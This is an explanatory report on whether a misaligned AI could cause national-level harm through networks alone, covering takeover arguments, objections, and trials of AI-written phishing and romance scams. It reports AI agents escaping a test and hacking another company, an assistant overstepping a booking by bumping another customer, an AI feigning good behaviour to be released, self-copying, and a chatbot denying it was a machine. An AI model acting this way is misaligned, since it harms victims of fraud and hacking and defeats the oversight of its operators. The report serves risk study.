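# Could a misaligned AI do serious harm by remote means alone? Scams, blackmail, persuasion, outrage campaigns and hacking

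## The question and the terms it needs

One question in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing damage, is whether an AI could do serious harm through a computer network alone. Many people new to the question are doubtful, because software has no hands and somebody can always switch off the computer it runs on. The usual reply is that much of human life, including crime, already passes through networks. According to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, a system with internet access could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer, and could pay, blackmail, trick or ask people to do the rest.

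Neither side of that exchange says how large the harm could be. A dishonest remote worker can ruin a customer or a small firm, but that is far from a catastrophe. The narrower question is therefore how much damage an AI pursuing aims nobody gave it could do by each remote route, and what abilities it would need first. This question is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, as Tuquero (2026) reported in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*.

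### What a remote-only AI can do

A remote-only AI is one that can affect the world only through digital messages, media, payments, code and network access. It can write a letter, imitate someone's voice on a phone call, produce a photograph, move money, hire a freelancer, run programs and break into computers. It cannot carry a parcel, repair a server or physically stop someone from unplugging the machine it runs on. For anything physical, it depends on people who help it, knowingly or not, or on machines already connected to a network. This dependence limits it less than it might seem to, because many factories, hospitals and ports stop working when their computers do.

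Lacking a body is only one of the things that may limit such a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, distinguishes three features of an AI's deployment. Criticality is the importance of the systems it touches, such as a power grid or a bank. Access means the channels open to it, and permissions are the actions it is allowed to take, such as running code or making payments. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with its own cloud computing account may use the same model, but only the agent has an opportunity to set up more copies of itself.

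### Misaligned, or misused

An AI is misaligned when it acts towards ends, or by means, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be conscious or malicious, and its goal can be ordinary. Tuquero describes a man who told his AI assistant in August 2026 to book a gym class. The assistant booked him into classes several weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow, and removed another customer from a waiting list to move him up it. The harm was trivial, but nobody had asked for it. Maarten Sap, who studies language technologies at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero that developers train these models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other expectations, such as not hacking into systems.

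Misuse is harm done by a person who directs an AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI as the adversary in misalignment. Its definition of misalignment is somewhat narrower than the one above, because it requires the AI to "knowingly" cause harm against the developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include instinctive biases left over from training, but it classes harm that the AI did not foresee as a mistake. The definition above is easier to apply to real incidents, because outsiders can see what an AI did but can seldom establish what it knew.

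Real cases can also combine misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). The two dangers are still worth distinguishing, if only because reducing one may increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what its user wants may do so for a malicious user too.

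The distinction also limits what evidence from human crime can prove. The *2025 IC3 Report*, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (2026), recorded 1,008,597 complaints for 2025 and losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. The great majority of these crimes were committed by people who never came near their victims, which is strong evidence that the routes are open. Some of those people used AI. *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that the FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time and found 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses.

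These cases are only partial evidence of ability, because in each one a person chose to commit the crime and may also have supplied much of the skill, from picking the victim to collecting the money. They are no evidence of propensity, which is how readily a model does a harmful thing, as distinct from whether it can, because a thief's motives don't show what an AI will do when nobody has told it to steal. Judging propensity requires cases in which the AI took the harmful step unasked, so a small incident like the gym booking can be better evidence than a billion-dollar fraud.

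Researchers and regulators increasingly treat an AI's ability and its propensity as separate things to measure. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call for assessing both when an AI might undermine human control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists a model's capabilities and its propensities as distinct sources of risk, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. Methods for measuring propensity are much less developed than those for measuring ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a proper formal model, offers one, and shows that the performance of systems with similar abilities differs predictably when they differ in a trait such as risk aversion.

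It is not settled whether more capable models are also more inclined to do harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) scored how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry, hacking and self-proliferation, and found the scores largely unrelated to a popular ranking of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, near the top of the ranking, had one of the highest propensity scores, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which also ranked high, scored much lower than most. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find unwanted behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. These findings may both be right, as they concern different behaviours. But it would be unsafe to infer that a model will hack because it is skilled at hacking, or that it lacks the skill because it behaves well.

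### Four levels of harm

Harm can be individual, organisational, national or global. A widower who sends his savings to an invented fiancée suffers individual harm. An IC3 brochure puts 2025 losses from romance and confidence fraud at $929 million. A company that pays a forged invoice suffers organisational harm. The brochure puts losses from this kind of fraud, which the FBI calls business email compromise, at $3 billion for the same year.

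The 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover is an example of harm at the national level. It shut factories for over a month, affected more than 5,000 organisations and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). Global harm would be something like malicious code that stopped hospitals, ports and banks on several continents in the same week.

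"Serious" here means at the national level or above. The levels are rough and reflect both how far the damage spreads and how much it costs. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, the British body that produced the Jaguar Land Rover estimate, uses a similar five-point scale that combines total cost with the number of people affected. *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the Centre placed the attack in Category 3, two below the top, even though it was the most expensive cyber event in the country's history.

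Small harms also add up. Few of the million complaints to the FBI describe anything that would trouble a government, and the average loss was $20,699, but together the losses are a national problem. The level therefore depends on the total harm caused by one AI, or by one group of agents acting together, however many victims share it.

California has put numbers on a similar idea. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) this means a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes over $1 billion in property damage and losses. The model must also have done at least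 one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Apart from the help with weapons, which mostly concerns misuse, this comes close to describing a misaligned remote-only AI. Theft expressly includes theft by false pretense, or fraud. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026).

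The definition is a useful but imperfect test of what counts as "serious". A single company could lose more than $1 billion with little effect on anyone else, which would meet the Californian definition but still be organisational harm. The Act does not define a "single incident", so it is unclear whether 50,000 frauds by one AI would count as one. Property includes intangible property, which presumably covers money and data, but it is less clear whether it covers a month of lost car production. A campaign that swung an election by lawful persuasion would fall outside the definition, since it need not kill anyone, destroy property or involve any of the listed acts. The two figures are best read as a floor, because harm well below them is hard to call serious, but harm above them is not necessarily national. AI companies have their own thresholds, which mostly concern what a model can do.

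### The capability bar

A capability bar is the combination of skill, scale and persistence that an AI needs to cause a given level of harm by a given route. Skill is how well the AI performs a single act, for instance how often a message deceives its reader. Scale is the number of acts and the cost of each. Persistence is the AI's ability to carry on after it is discovered, when the bank has frozen the account, the platform has deleted the profile and the developer is trying to shut the system down.

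Suppose that an AI can persuade one person in 200 to send it $20,000, roughly the average loss in the FBI's figures. If it holds 200 conversations, it finds one victim, and the harm is individual. If it holds 200,000 conversations a week with the same skill, it takes $20 million a week from 1,000 people. After a year, the total is $1.04 billion from 52,000 people, which is above the Californian figure. At two hours per conversation, a human gang would need 10,000 full-time callers to match it. The AI would need computing power, telephone lines and somewhere to put the money. But if banks and telephone companies shut the operation down after a week, the total stays at $20 million, which would be dreadful for the thousand households affected but would not amount to a national event.

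The example overstates the AI's prospects by assuming a constant success rate. A large campaign attracts warnings, and people who have heard a warning are presumably harder to fool, so the success rate tends to fall as a campaign grows. But $1.04 billion is only about 5% of the losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025, and a campaign of that size, spread over a year and many disguises, might not stand out from ordinary crime.

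At the start of 2026, persistence had the least evidence of the three parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In one laboratory study, however, researchers presented a model with code and weights as its own, and it copied them to new servers. The report predates the incidents of summer 2026. A related term, rogue deployment, means AI agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them.

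### Words for the attacks

Social engineering means getting into a system, or getting money, by deceiving a person rather than by breaking technical defences. Phishing is sending a deceptive message to make someone click, pay or reveal a secret. Phishing and spoofing (faking the sender's identity) together drew 191,561 complaints in the IC3 figures for 2025, more than any other type of crime. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at one particular person. A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that passes for a real person, and a sock puppet is a false online identity presented as an independent person.

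In hacking, a zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix exists when an attacker uses it. Singer and colleagues cite AI models finding and exploiting such flaws as an example of a risk that went from hypothetical to documented within a year. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that others install in good faith, and can reach many victims through one supplier.

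### The cases and what to ask of them

This report draws its evidence from ten cases, starting with the argument that internet access is enough and the objections to it. Fraud, blackmail, mass persuasion, recruitment and hacking each have at least one case. The selection favours cases with a measured result, an identifiable victim or a loss estimated in money. Some are experiments on people or on models. Others are incidents from 2026 in which AI agents attacked real people and systems, and these are the most direct evidence about propensity. Past cyberattacks by humans show how large the damage can get, and written thresholds show what companies and regulators count as serious harm. The selection leaves out attacks that nobody discovered, so it is tilted towards those that were noticed and, often, stopped.

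Each case raises three questions: what level of harm it reached, what stopped it there, and how much more skill, scale or persistence it would have needed to reach the next level. The answer to the third is always partly conjecture, and how good the conjecture is depends on why the case ended. An attack that failed because the defences held gives some idea of how much more was needed, whereas an experiment that ended because the researchers had their data gives none.

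## The argument that internet access is enough, and the objections to it

The first case is an argument with a larger claim than any of the others. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that AI systems able to act only through the internet could defeat all of humanity. He defines defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, which is far above the national level at which harm counts as "serious".

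### Karnofsky's five premises

Karnofsky's reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Someone builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. It need not be cleverer than a capable human.
2. Training this AI takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer can run hundreds of millions of copies on the computers that trained it.
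3. The copies share the aim of disempowering humanity, and they coordinate.
4. Acting only over the internet, they can gain money, human helpers and computers that nobody can switch off.
5. From that base they can build enough weapons, or take control of enough of other people's equipment, to overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs share a hostile aim, and leaves the question of why they might form one to later essays. His argument is therefore about what such AIs could do, and gives no evidence about how likely AIs are to have that aim.

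The number of copies comes from a division. Karnofsky starts from a forecasting report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He supposes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The same amount of computation could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces. Karnofsky treats this figure as a starting point, because the copies could earn money and rent more hardware. The result depends heavily on the two inputs. If one copy needed ten times as much computation, there would be only 30 million. But Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions, under which human-level AI arrives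 later, would give a higher figure than his.

The copies could make money by trading in financial markets or selling research, and spend it on more computing power, which can be rented online from companies such as Amazon. They might win human helpers by manipulation, threats or honest offers, such as a promise of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. A helper could acquire property and servers in their own name, so the AIs' base would look to the authorities like any other private business. Alternatively, AIs working inside a company could exploit holes in its security so that its servers appeared to managers to be doing profitable work while they did something else.

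Karnofsky argues that keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because most of the world's computers would then be available to any AI that got loose. It could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit a few allies and grow from there. Karnofsky uses the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe this situation.

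Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by arguing that they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money. He also asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about a similar number of disembodied AIs.

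The comparison works well for what a remote attacker can do, but it leaves out the AIs' dependence on Earth's chips and electricity. People on another planet would have their own food and power. Karnofsky accepts that the possibility of unplugging servers would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find a way round it. His argument depends heavily on that expectation, and he describes the appendix that supports it as "necessarily speculative".

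### Versions with more skill or fewer copies

An older version of the argument involves a single, far more intelligent AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system with what he called cognitive superpowers, including hacking, manipulating people and designing weapons. In one of his scenarios, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours retells it, researchers test an AI carefully, find nothing wrong and connect it to the internet. It has behaved well only because it could tell that good behaviour would get it released. The economy booms, and then one day everyone dies, perhaps from a weapon the AI has made in secret.

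Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's companion website compares an AI without a body to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It suggests that a sufficiently smart AI could take over robots by hacking or social engineering, but might not need robots, because a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory could be enough.

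In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt took a position between these two. He wrote four short scenarios about "GPT2030++", an imagined successor to the language model GPT-4. GPT2030++ is better than humans at programming, hacking and persuasion, thinks five times as fast and can copy itself, but plans only about as well as a person.

- A user tells the system to keep collecting facts about physics. It breaks into other computers so that it can collect them faster, and then disrupts power grids and communications so that nobody can shut it down.
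- Companies compete by making their AIs more and more ruthless, until one AI hides a means of making poison in cheap household robots and uses them to eliminate its rivals.
- A government uses the system to attack a limited target. Some copies lose the restriction and go on infecting devices until the world's digital infrastructure fails.
- Terrorists steal a biological AI model and use it to design a virus.

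Steinhardt estimated a 3% to 20% chance that something like each scenario was possible, which is different from the chance that it will happen. He also checked the details with specialists and learned that some scenarios would be harder than he had expected. Computer systems engineers told him that running a large AI on hacked consumer machines would be around 1,000 times less efficient than running it on specialised chips. Two biologists thought the virus as described was probably infeasible, though they considered other routes to a deadly virus more realistic. In the end, he found the ruthless companies and the runaway cyberattack the most plausible.

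The three positions set very different capability bars:

| Version | Skill | Scale | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | That of a highly paid professional | Hundreds of millions of cooperating copies | A protected base, held long enough to build up arms |
| Bostrom; Yudkowsky and Soares | Far beyond any human | One system and perhaps a few helpers | Little, if it stays hidden until it has won |
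| Steinhardt's runaway cyberattack | Superhuman at hacking, human-level at planning | Copies on a large share of the world's devices | Reinfects devices faster than people can clean them |

Evidence for one version of the argument may therefore be weak evidence for another. A model that persuades people as well as a good salesperson is persuasive enough for Karnofsky's argument, but that skill would be no use in Bostrom's scenario, where a single system has to outwit everyone.

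### Skill, numbers and a shared aim

Karnofsky's premise about human-level skill has gained the most support since 2022. The research group METR measures the length of task that an AI can complete with a success rate of about 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Clark (2026), *Import AI 455*, that length grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

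AI's ability to do work with no clear measure of success remains in doubt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Taking over the world is an extremely open-ended task. Fraud and hacking are much less open-ended, because an attacker can see whether the money arrived or the password worked. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore bring national-level harm much closer without adding much support for Karnofsky's conclusion.

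Karnofsky's population of 300 million copies is a scenario for the mid-2030s. Running them all at once would take 3 × 10²² FLOP per second, and Steinhardt estimated the world's computing power in 2023 at about 10²². That total has grown since, and serious harm requires far fewer copies. The hypothetical billion-dollar fraud described earlier took the work of 10,000 full-time callers, one thirty-thousandth of Karnofsky's population.

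The assumption of a shared aim is harder to defend. Copies of one model may well cooperate, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 pooled their work. But defenders have AI too, and if most of the AIs owned by other companies and governments do what their owners want, they will be looking for intruders, repairing software and tracing stolen money.

Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between many owners does not help if the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and coordinate against them. This is true, but it assumes the point in dispute. A reader commenting on the 80,000 Hours article argues instead that if AIs gather power slowly, rivals with other goals will have time to appear, and each may see the others as its greatest threat.

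Defensive AI does not guarantee protection either. An attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have missed, and a hospital may take months to install a fix that an AI wrote in minutes. The balance between attack and defence depends more on how quickly ordinary organisations fix the flaws that models find than on who has the best model.

### Ability and power

Another objection is that skill would not be enough, even if an AI had it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect people and organisations to stay in control of it. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A brilliant fraudster who cannot open a bank account, for example, lacks power in this sense.

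Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, Karnofsky's copies could become better traders by doing research, but research alone would not get them past a bank's identity checks or a court order freezing their account.

Narayanan and Kapoor back this view by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critical reply, says that evidence is already overturning both predictions. It reports that language models have overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and are about 20% behind the best human forecasters, with parity projected for mid-2027.

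*Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. But the donors were giving away part of a £1 bonus to a good cause. Sending one's savings to a stranger, or letting an AI into a locked server room, is a much bigger sacrifice, so the experiment doesn't settle the prediction about self-interest.

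Institutions can also hand power to an AI, which then doesn't need to overcome them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests that such systems would gain influence mainly by being useful to decision-makers in many fields and by controlling the information that reaches them. The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor concedes that intelligence is not sufficient for power, but argues that an AI could hire people to get around its limits, just as powerful people hire physicists.

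Against this, *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that a chess program far better than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces. The means available to a remote-only AI likewise depend on the access and permissions people have given it.

The objection is much stronger against conquest than against national-level harm. Turning money into an army takes time and many visible purchases, which gives institutions plenty of chances to intervene. But a rich country's institutions did not stop the attack on Jaguar Land Rover from doing national-level harm. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that institutions need serious reforms and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, which suggests that some of the outside limits on AI still have to be built.

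### Electricity and chips

AIs also depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. The commenter on the 80,000 Hours article thinks an AI would lose a war with humanity today because "it needs electricity to live and we don't".

This dependence may not be permanent. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and multiplying if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%.

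Lee's doubts are mostly about the physical world. Humanoid robots lack the dexterity of a human hand and wear out quickly. Much of what chip workers know has never been written down. Lee thinks that if they all vanished, leaving their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and the AIs to learn the rest by trial and error.

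The two also disagree about a halfway stage in which AIs direct human workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thinks it would take far more, because somebody has to be at each mine and up each telephone pole.

For now, an AI that killed everyone would destroy its own means of survival, because it depends on people for physical work. That dependence offers much less protection against harms short of extinction. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they wiped out humanity, but that they could plausibly take over the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, as human rulers always have.

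Dependence on infrastructure also doesn't restrain a system that doesn't look ahead. In Steinhardt's runaway cyberattack scenario, the copies wreck the infrastructure they run on because their only aim is to spread. People also can't easily exploit an AI's need for electricity, because hospitals and water pumps need it too. To cut off only the AI, they would have to know which machines it was using.

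### Conceivable and probable

One objection to all these scenarios is that a disaster can be conceivable without being probable. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that AI safety researchers' accounts of losing control of AI show only that catastrophe is conceivable, and give little guidance on what to do. They say these accounts rely on a series of conditional probabilities and never specify how an AI would turn a misaligned aim into large-scale damage.

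The probability that every premise in a chain is true does fall quickly as the chain gets longer. If each of Karnofsky's five premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. But this calculation covers only one path to harm, and there may be others. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with nuclear weapons, since anyone who tried in 1945 to predict how the danger would play out would almost certainly have been wrong, even though the danger was real. Karnofsky claims only that an attack could succeed, and thinks that people who build such systems should have to explain why they would not be dangerous. His argument is a good reason to study the risk, but it doesn't estimate how large the risk is.

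Dubber and Lazar do take the danger seriously. They argue that states have strong reasons to build autonomous cyberweapons aimed at electricity, fuel and water supplies, and that losing control of one could be catastrophic even without superintelligence. Unlike a rogue drone, which soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, a program can copy itself and carry on. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind.

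Their scenario has a clearer mechanism than Karnofsky's because a state would already have supplied the aim, the targets and much of the skill. Misalignment would become a factor only when the weapon escaped its owner's control, so the scenario is weak evidence about what an ordinary AI model could do on its own initiative.

### Harms that compound

Several routes together might be enough even if no single one is. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explores this possibility without the assumptions that make the other arguments contentious. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, supposes that power stays spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for humans to follow, and that no AI has insatiable goals.

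In his model, AI will cause several distinct harms, these will interact so that the total is much greater than the sum of what each would have done alone, and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. By this he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or, for example, a permanent dictatorship.

The interaction comes mainly from damage to society's ability to respond. Bales describes four ways in which this could happen:

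- Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which weakens the state.
- Constant emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves from much of the harm, so those with the most power to act have less reason to.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Other harms lower the skill and persistence that an AI needs to do serious harm. A cyberattack that a healthy country would contain in a week might do far more damage in a country that already had all of these problems. Bales argues that an AI takeover would likewise require less capability in such a world, because people would already have handed much of the power to AI systems and would be worse at noticing and resisting an attempt.

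Bales concentrates on how things could go wrong and does not claim that any of this is likely. He admits that harms can also offset one another, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation, and he leaves aside the possibility that AI will help cyber defence more than attack. Criminals, careless companies and governments would cause much of the catastrophe he describes, and some of the harms, such as unemployment, would not come from an attack at all. Very little of the total would therefore count as harm by one misaligned AI, even if such an AI carried out the final attack.

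## Phishing and long confidence scams: what trials on people show

Most versions of the takeover argument assume that an AI could raise money or win helpers by deceiving people. This is easier to test than their other assumptions, because an ethics board may allow researchers to send a volunteer a harmless fake email. In these trials, researchers told the AI to deceive, so the results are evidence of how well it can deceive people, not of how likely it is to try on its own. In a 2026 incident, by contrast, an agent phished without being told to.

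### Clicks on fake emails

The best-known trial dates from late 2024. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent fake emails to 101 volunteers, mostly students and others with ties to universities. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that anyone would record their clicks. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of about 25, with these results:

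- 12% clicked on an ordinary scam email, which the researchers had toned down until it got past spam filters.
- 54% clicked on an email by human phishing experts.
- 54% clicked on emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent by itself.
- 56% clicked on emails from the same system that a person had checked and sometimes corrected.

The AI system started with the affiliation and field of work each volunteer gave at sign-up. An agent running on GPT-4o searched the web, usually read two to five sources, and compiled a profile of the person's interests, recent projects and colleagues. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote an email to suit the profile. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The same work took the researchers about 34 minutes per target when they did it by hand for four targets, and cost about four cents when the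 AI did it.

The AI and the human experts both scored 54%, but the experts wrote a single email, offering work on interdisciplinary research projects, and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote a different email to each person. The trial therefore did not compare the AI with a human who had studied each target. The groups were also so small that each of these rates has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Of the 101 volunteers, 41 neither clicked nor promptly claimed their reward. Some of them may never have opened the email, so the rates among people who read it could be higher. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates, so it is not evidence about newer models despite its later date.

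A much larger trial compared AI with a human who did study each target. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent fake emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. Their system started with only an email address and used fairly small models running on their own hardware. Of those sent a personalised AI email, 10.4% clicked, compared with about 4% of those sent a generic one. A security researcher also wrote emails by hand to 100 employees, after reading about each for five minutes, and 24% of them clicked, more than twice the rate for the personalised AI emails.

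The conditions of the two trials probably explain much of the gap between 54% and 10%. The university had trained its staff to recognise phishing and warned them a week before the first emails arrived. The models were also weaker than the commercial ones that Heiding and colleagues used. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by one of the research institutes involved, cites these reasons to argue that the true effect of AI personalisation is larger. However, the university had also set its spam filter to let the test emails through, which it would not do for a criminal. This may have made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them.

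More information about a target did not make the AI more convincing. Employees with the most material about them online clicked about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that when their models had a lot of material, the models paraphrased more and used fewer of the concrete details that make an email seem personal. People with a large public profile may also be warier, though the results from the generic emails only weakly support this.

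The one trial on older people had a low click rate. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked. This rate can't be compared directly with the students' 54%, because these emails came from templates and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email.

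All of these trials measured whether people clicked. A click does the victim no harm until they type in a password or card number or install something, and even then the thief has to get past a second login check or the bank. In these trials, the people who clicked landed on a page from the researchers. Heiding and colleagues list what happens after the click as a question for future research.

### A week of friendship

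A confidence scam depends on the victim's trust rather than the moment's inattention that phishing exploits. In romance-baiting, criminals spend weeks or months building an online romance or friendship with someone, then lead them to a fake investment site. The site shows invented profits until the victim tries to withdraw money. According to IC3, cryptocurrency investment fraud, which often works this way, cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of online crime.

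Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI could do the befriending in a long confidence scam. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one a person and the other an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and designed to text like a person. The participants believed that both were people they were getting to know for a study of online relationships. Both partners followed the same plan, adapted from real scammers' handbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

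In a group of 22, participants complied with 46% of the AI's requests (about ten people) and 18% of the humans' requests (about four). They also reported trusting the AI more, on a combined score from three questionnaires, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One participant called its company "almost addictive". Several suspected at some point that it was a machine, but nearly all of them accepted its denials.

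The difference in compliance is weaker evidence than the difference in trust, because the human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity app. Some participants may have preferred the AI's app. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their job, and experienced scammers might have done better. The researchers had asked participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the trial could not measure how many people would have ignored the first message, as most strangers presumably would.

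Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. Gressel and colleagues chose it because real victims often have to install a fraudulent investment app, and because no ethics board would let them take anyone's money. The 46% figure shows that people will do a small favour for a friend they have known for a week who is secretly an AI, but it gives little idea of how many would send that friend $40,000.

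The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, the guarded sites in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates run these frauds. Most were low-level workers, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff had the job of finding victims and building trust, which is done almost entirely by text message. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily to polish, translate or draft messages. None of the 145 described a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

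Two of their explanations bear on what an AI could do alone. Trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to AI models. The syndicates also had their most skilled people take the money, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. Price matters less to an AI acting for itself, since it has no captive workforce and might be running on stolen computing power. But the second explanation suggests that experienced criminals regard the final stage as the hardest, and the trials give the least evidence about that stage.

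### Personal details and synthetic voices

Three further studies from 2026 measured opinions instead of behaviour. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails that mentioned their workplace, job or colleagues. The emails had four levels of personal detail. The odds that a worker said they would open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. Workers' ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per level, and wrong or vague details made workers suspicious.

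The workers knew that every email was fake, so their answers can't predict how many would click during normal work. As the emails became more personal, workers who did not intend to click became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. If people behave like this at work, security teams would take longer to notice a personalised campaign, which could matter more to a large campaign than the click rate.

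In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) drew such details from the public posts of 200 Instagram accounts and had AI models use them to write more than 18,000 emails. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough, because additional posts added little. A typical email used only one or two true facts, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model invented the rest. Human raters found these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails, but the researchers sent none of them to the account holders.

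In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short openings of scam calls to 22 listeners. Eight were recordings of people and eight were synthetic voices reading the same scripts. The listeners classified 37.5% of the clips correctly, while guessing would have got about half right. They relied on pauses, filler words and signs of emotion, but the synthetic clips contained all of these. Most listeners took six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

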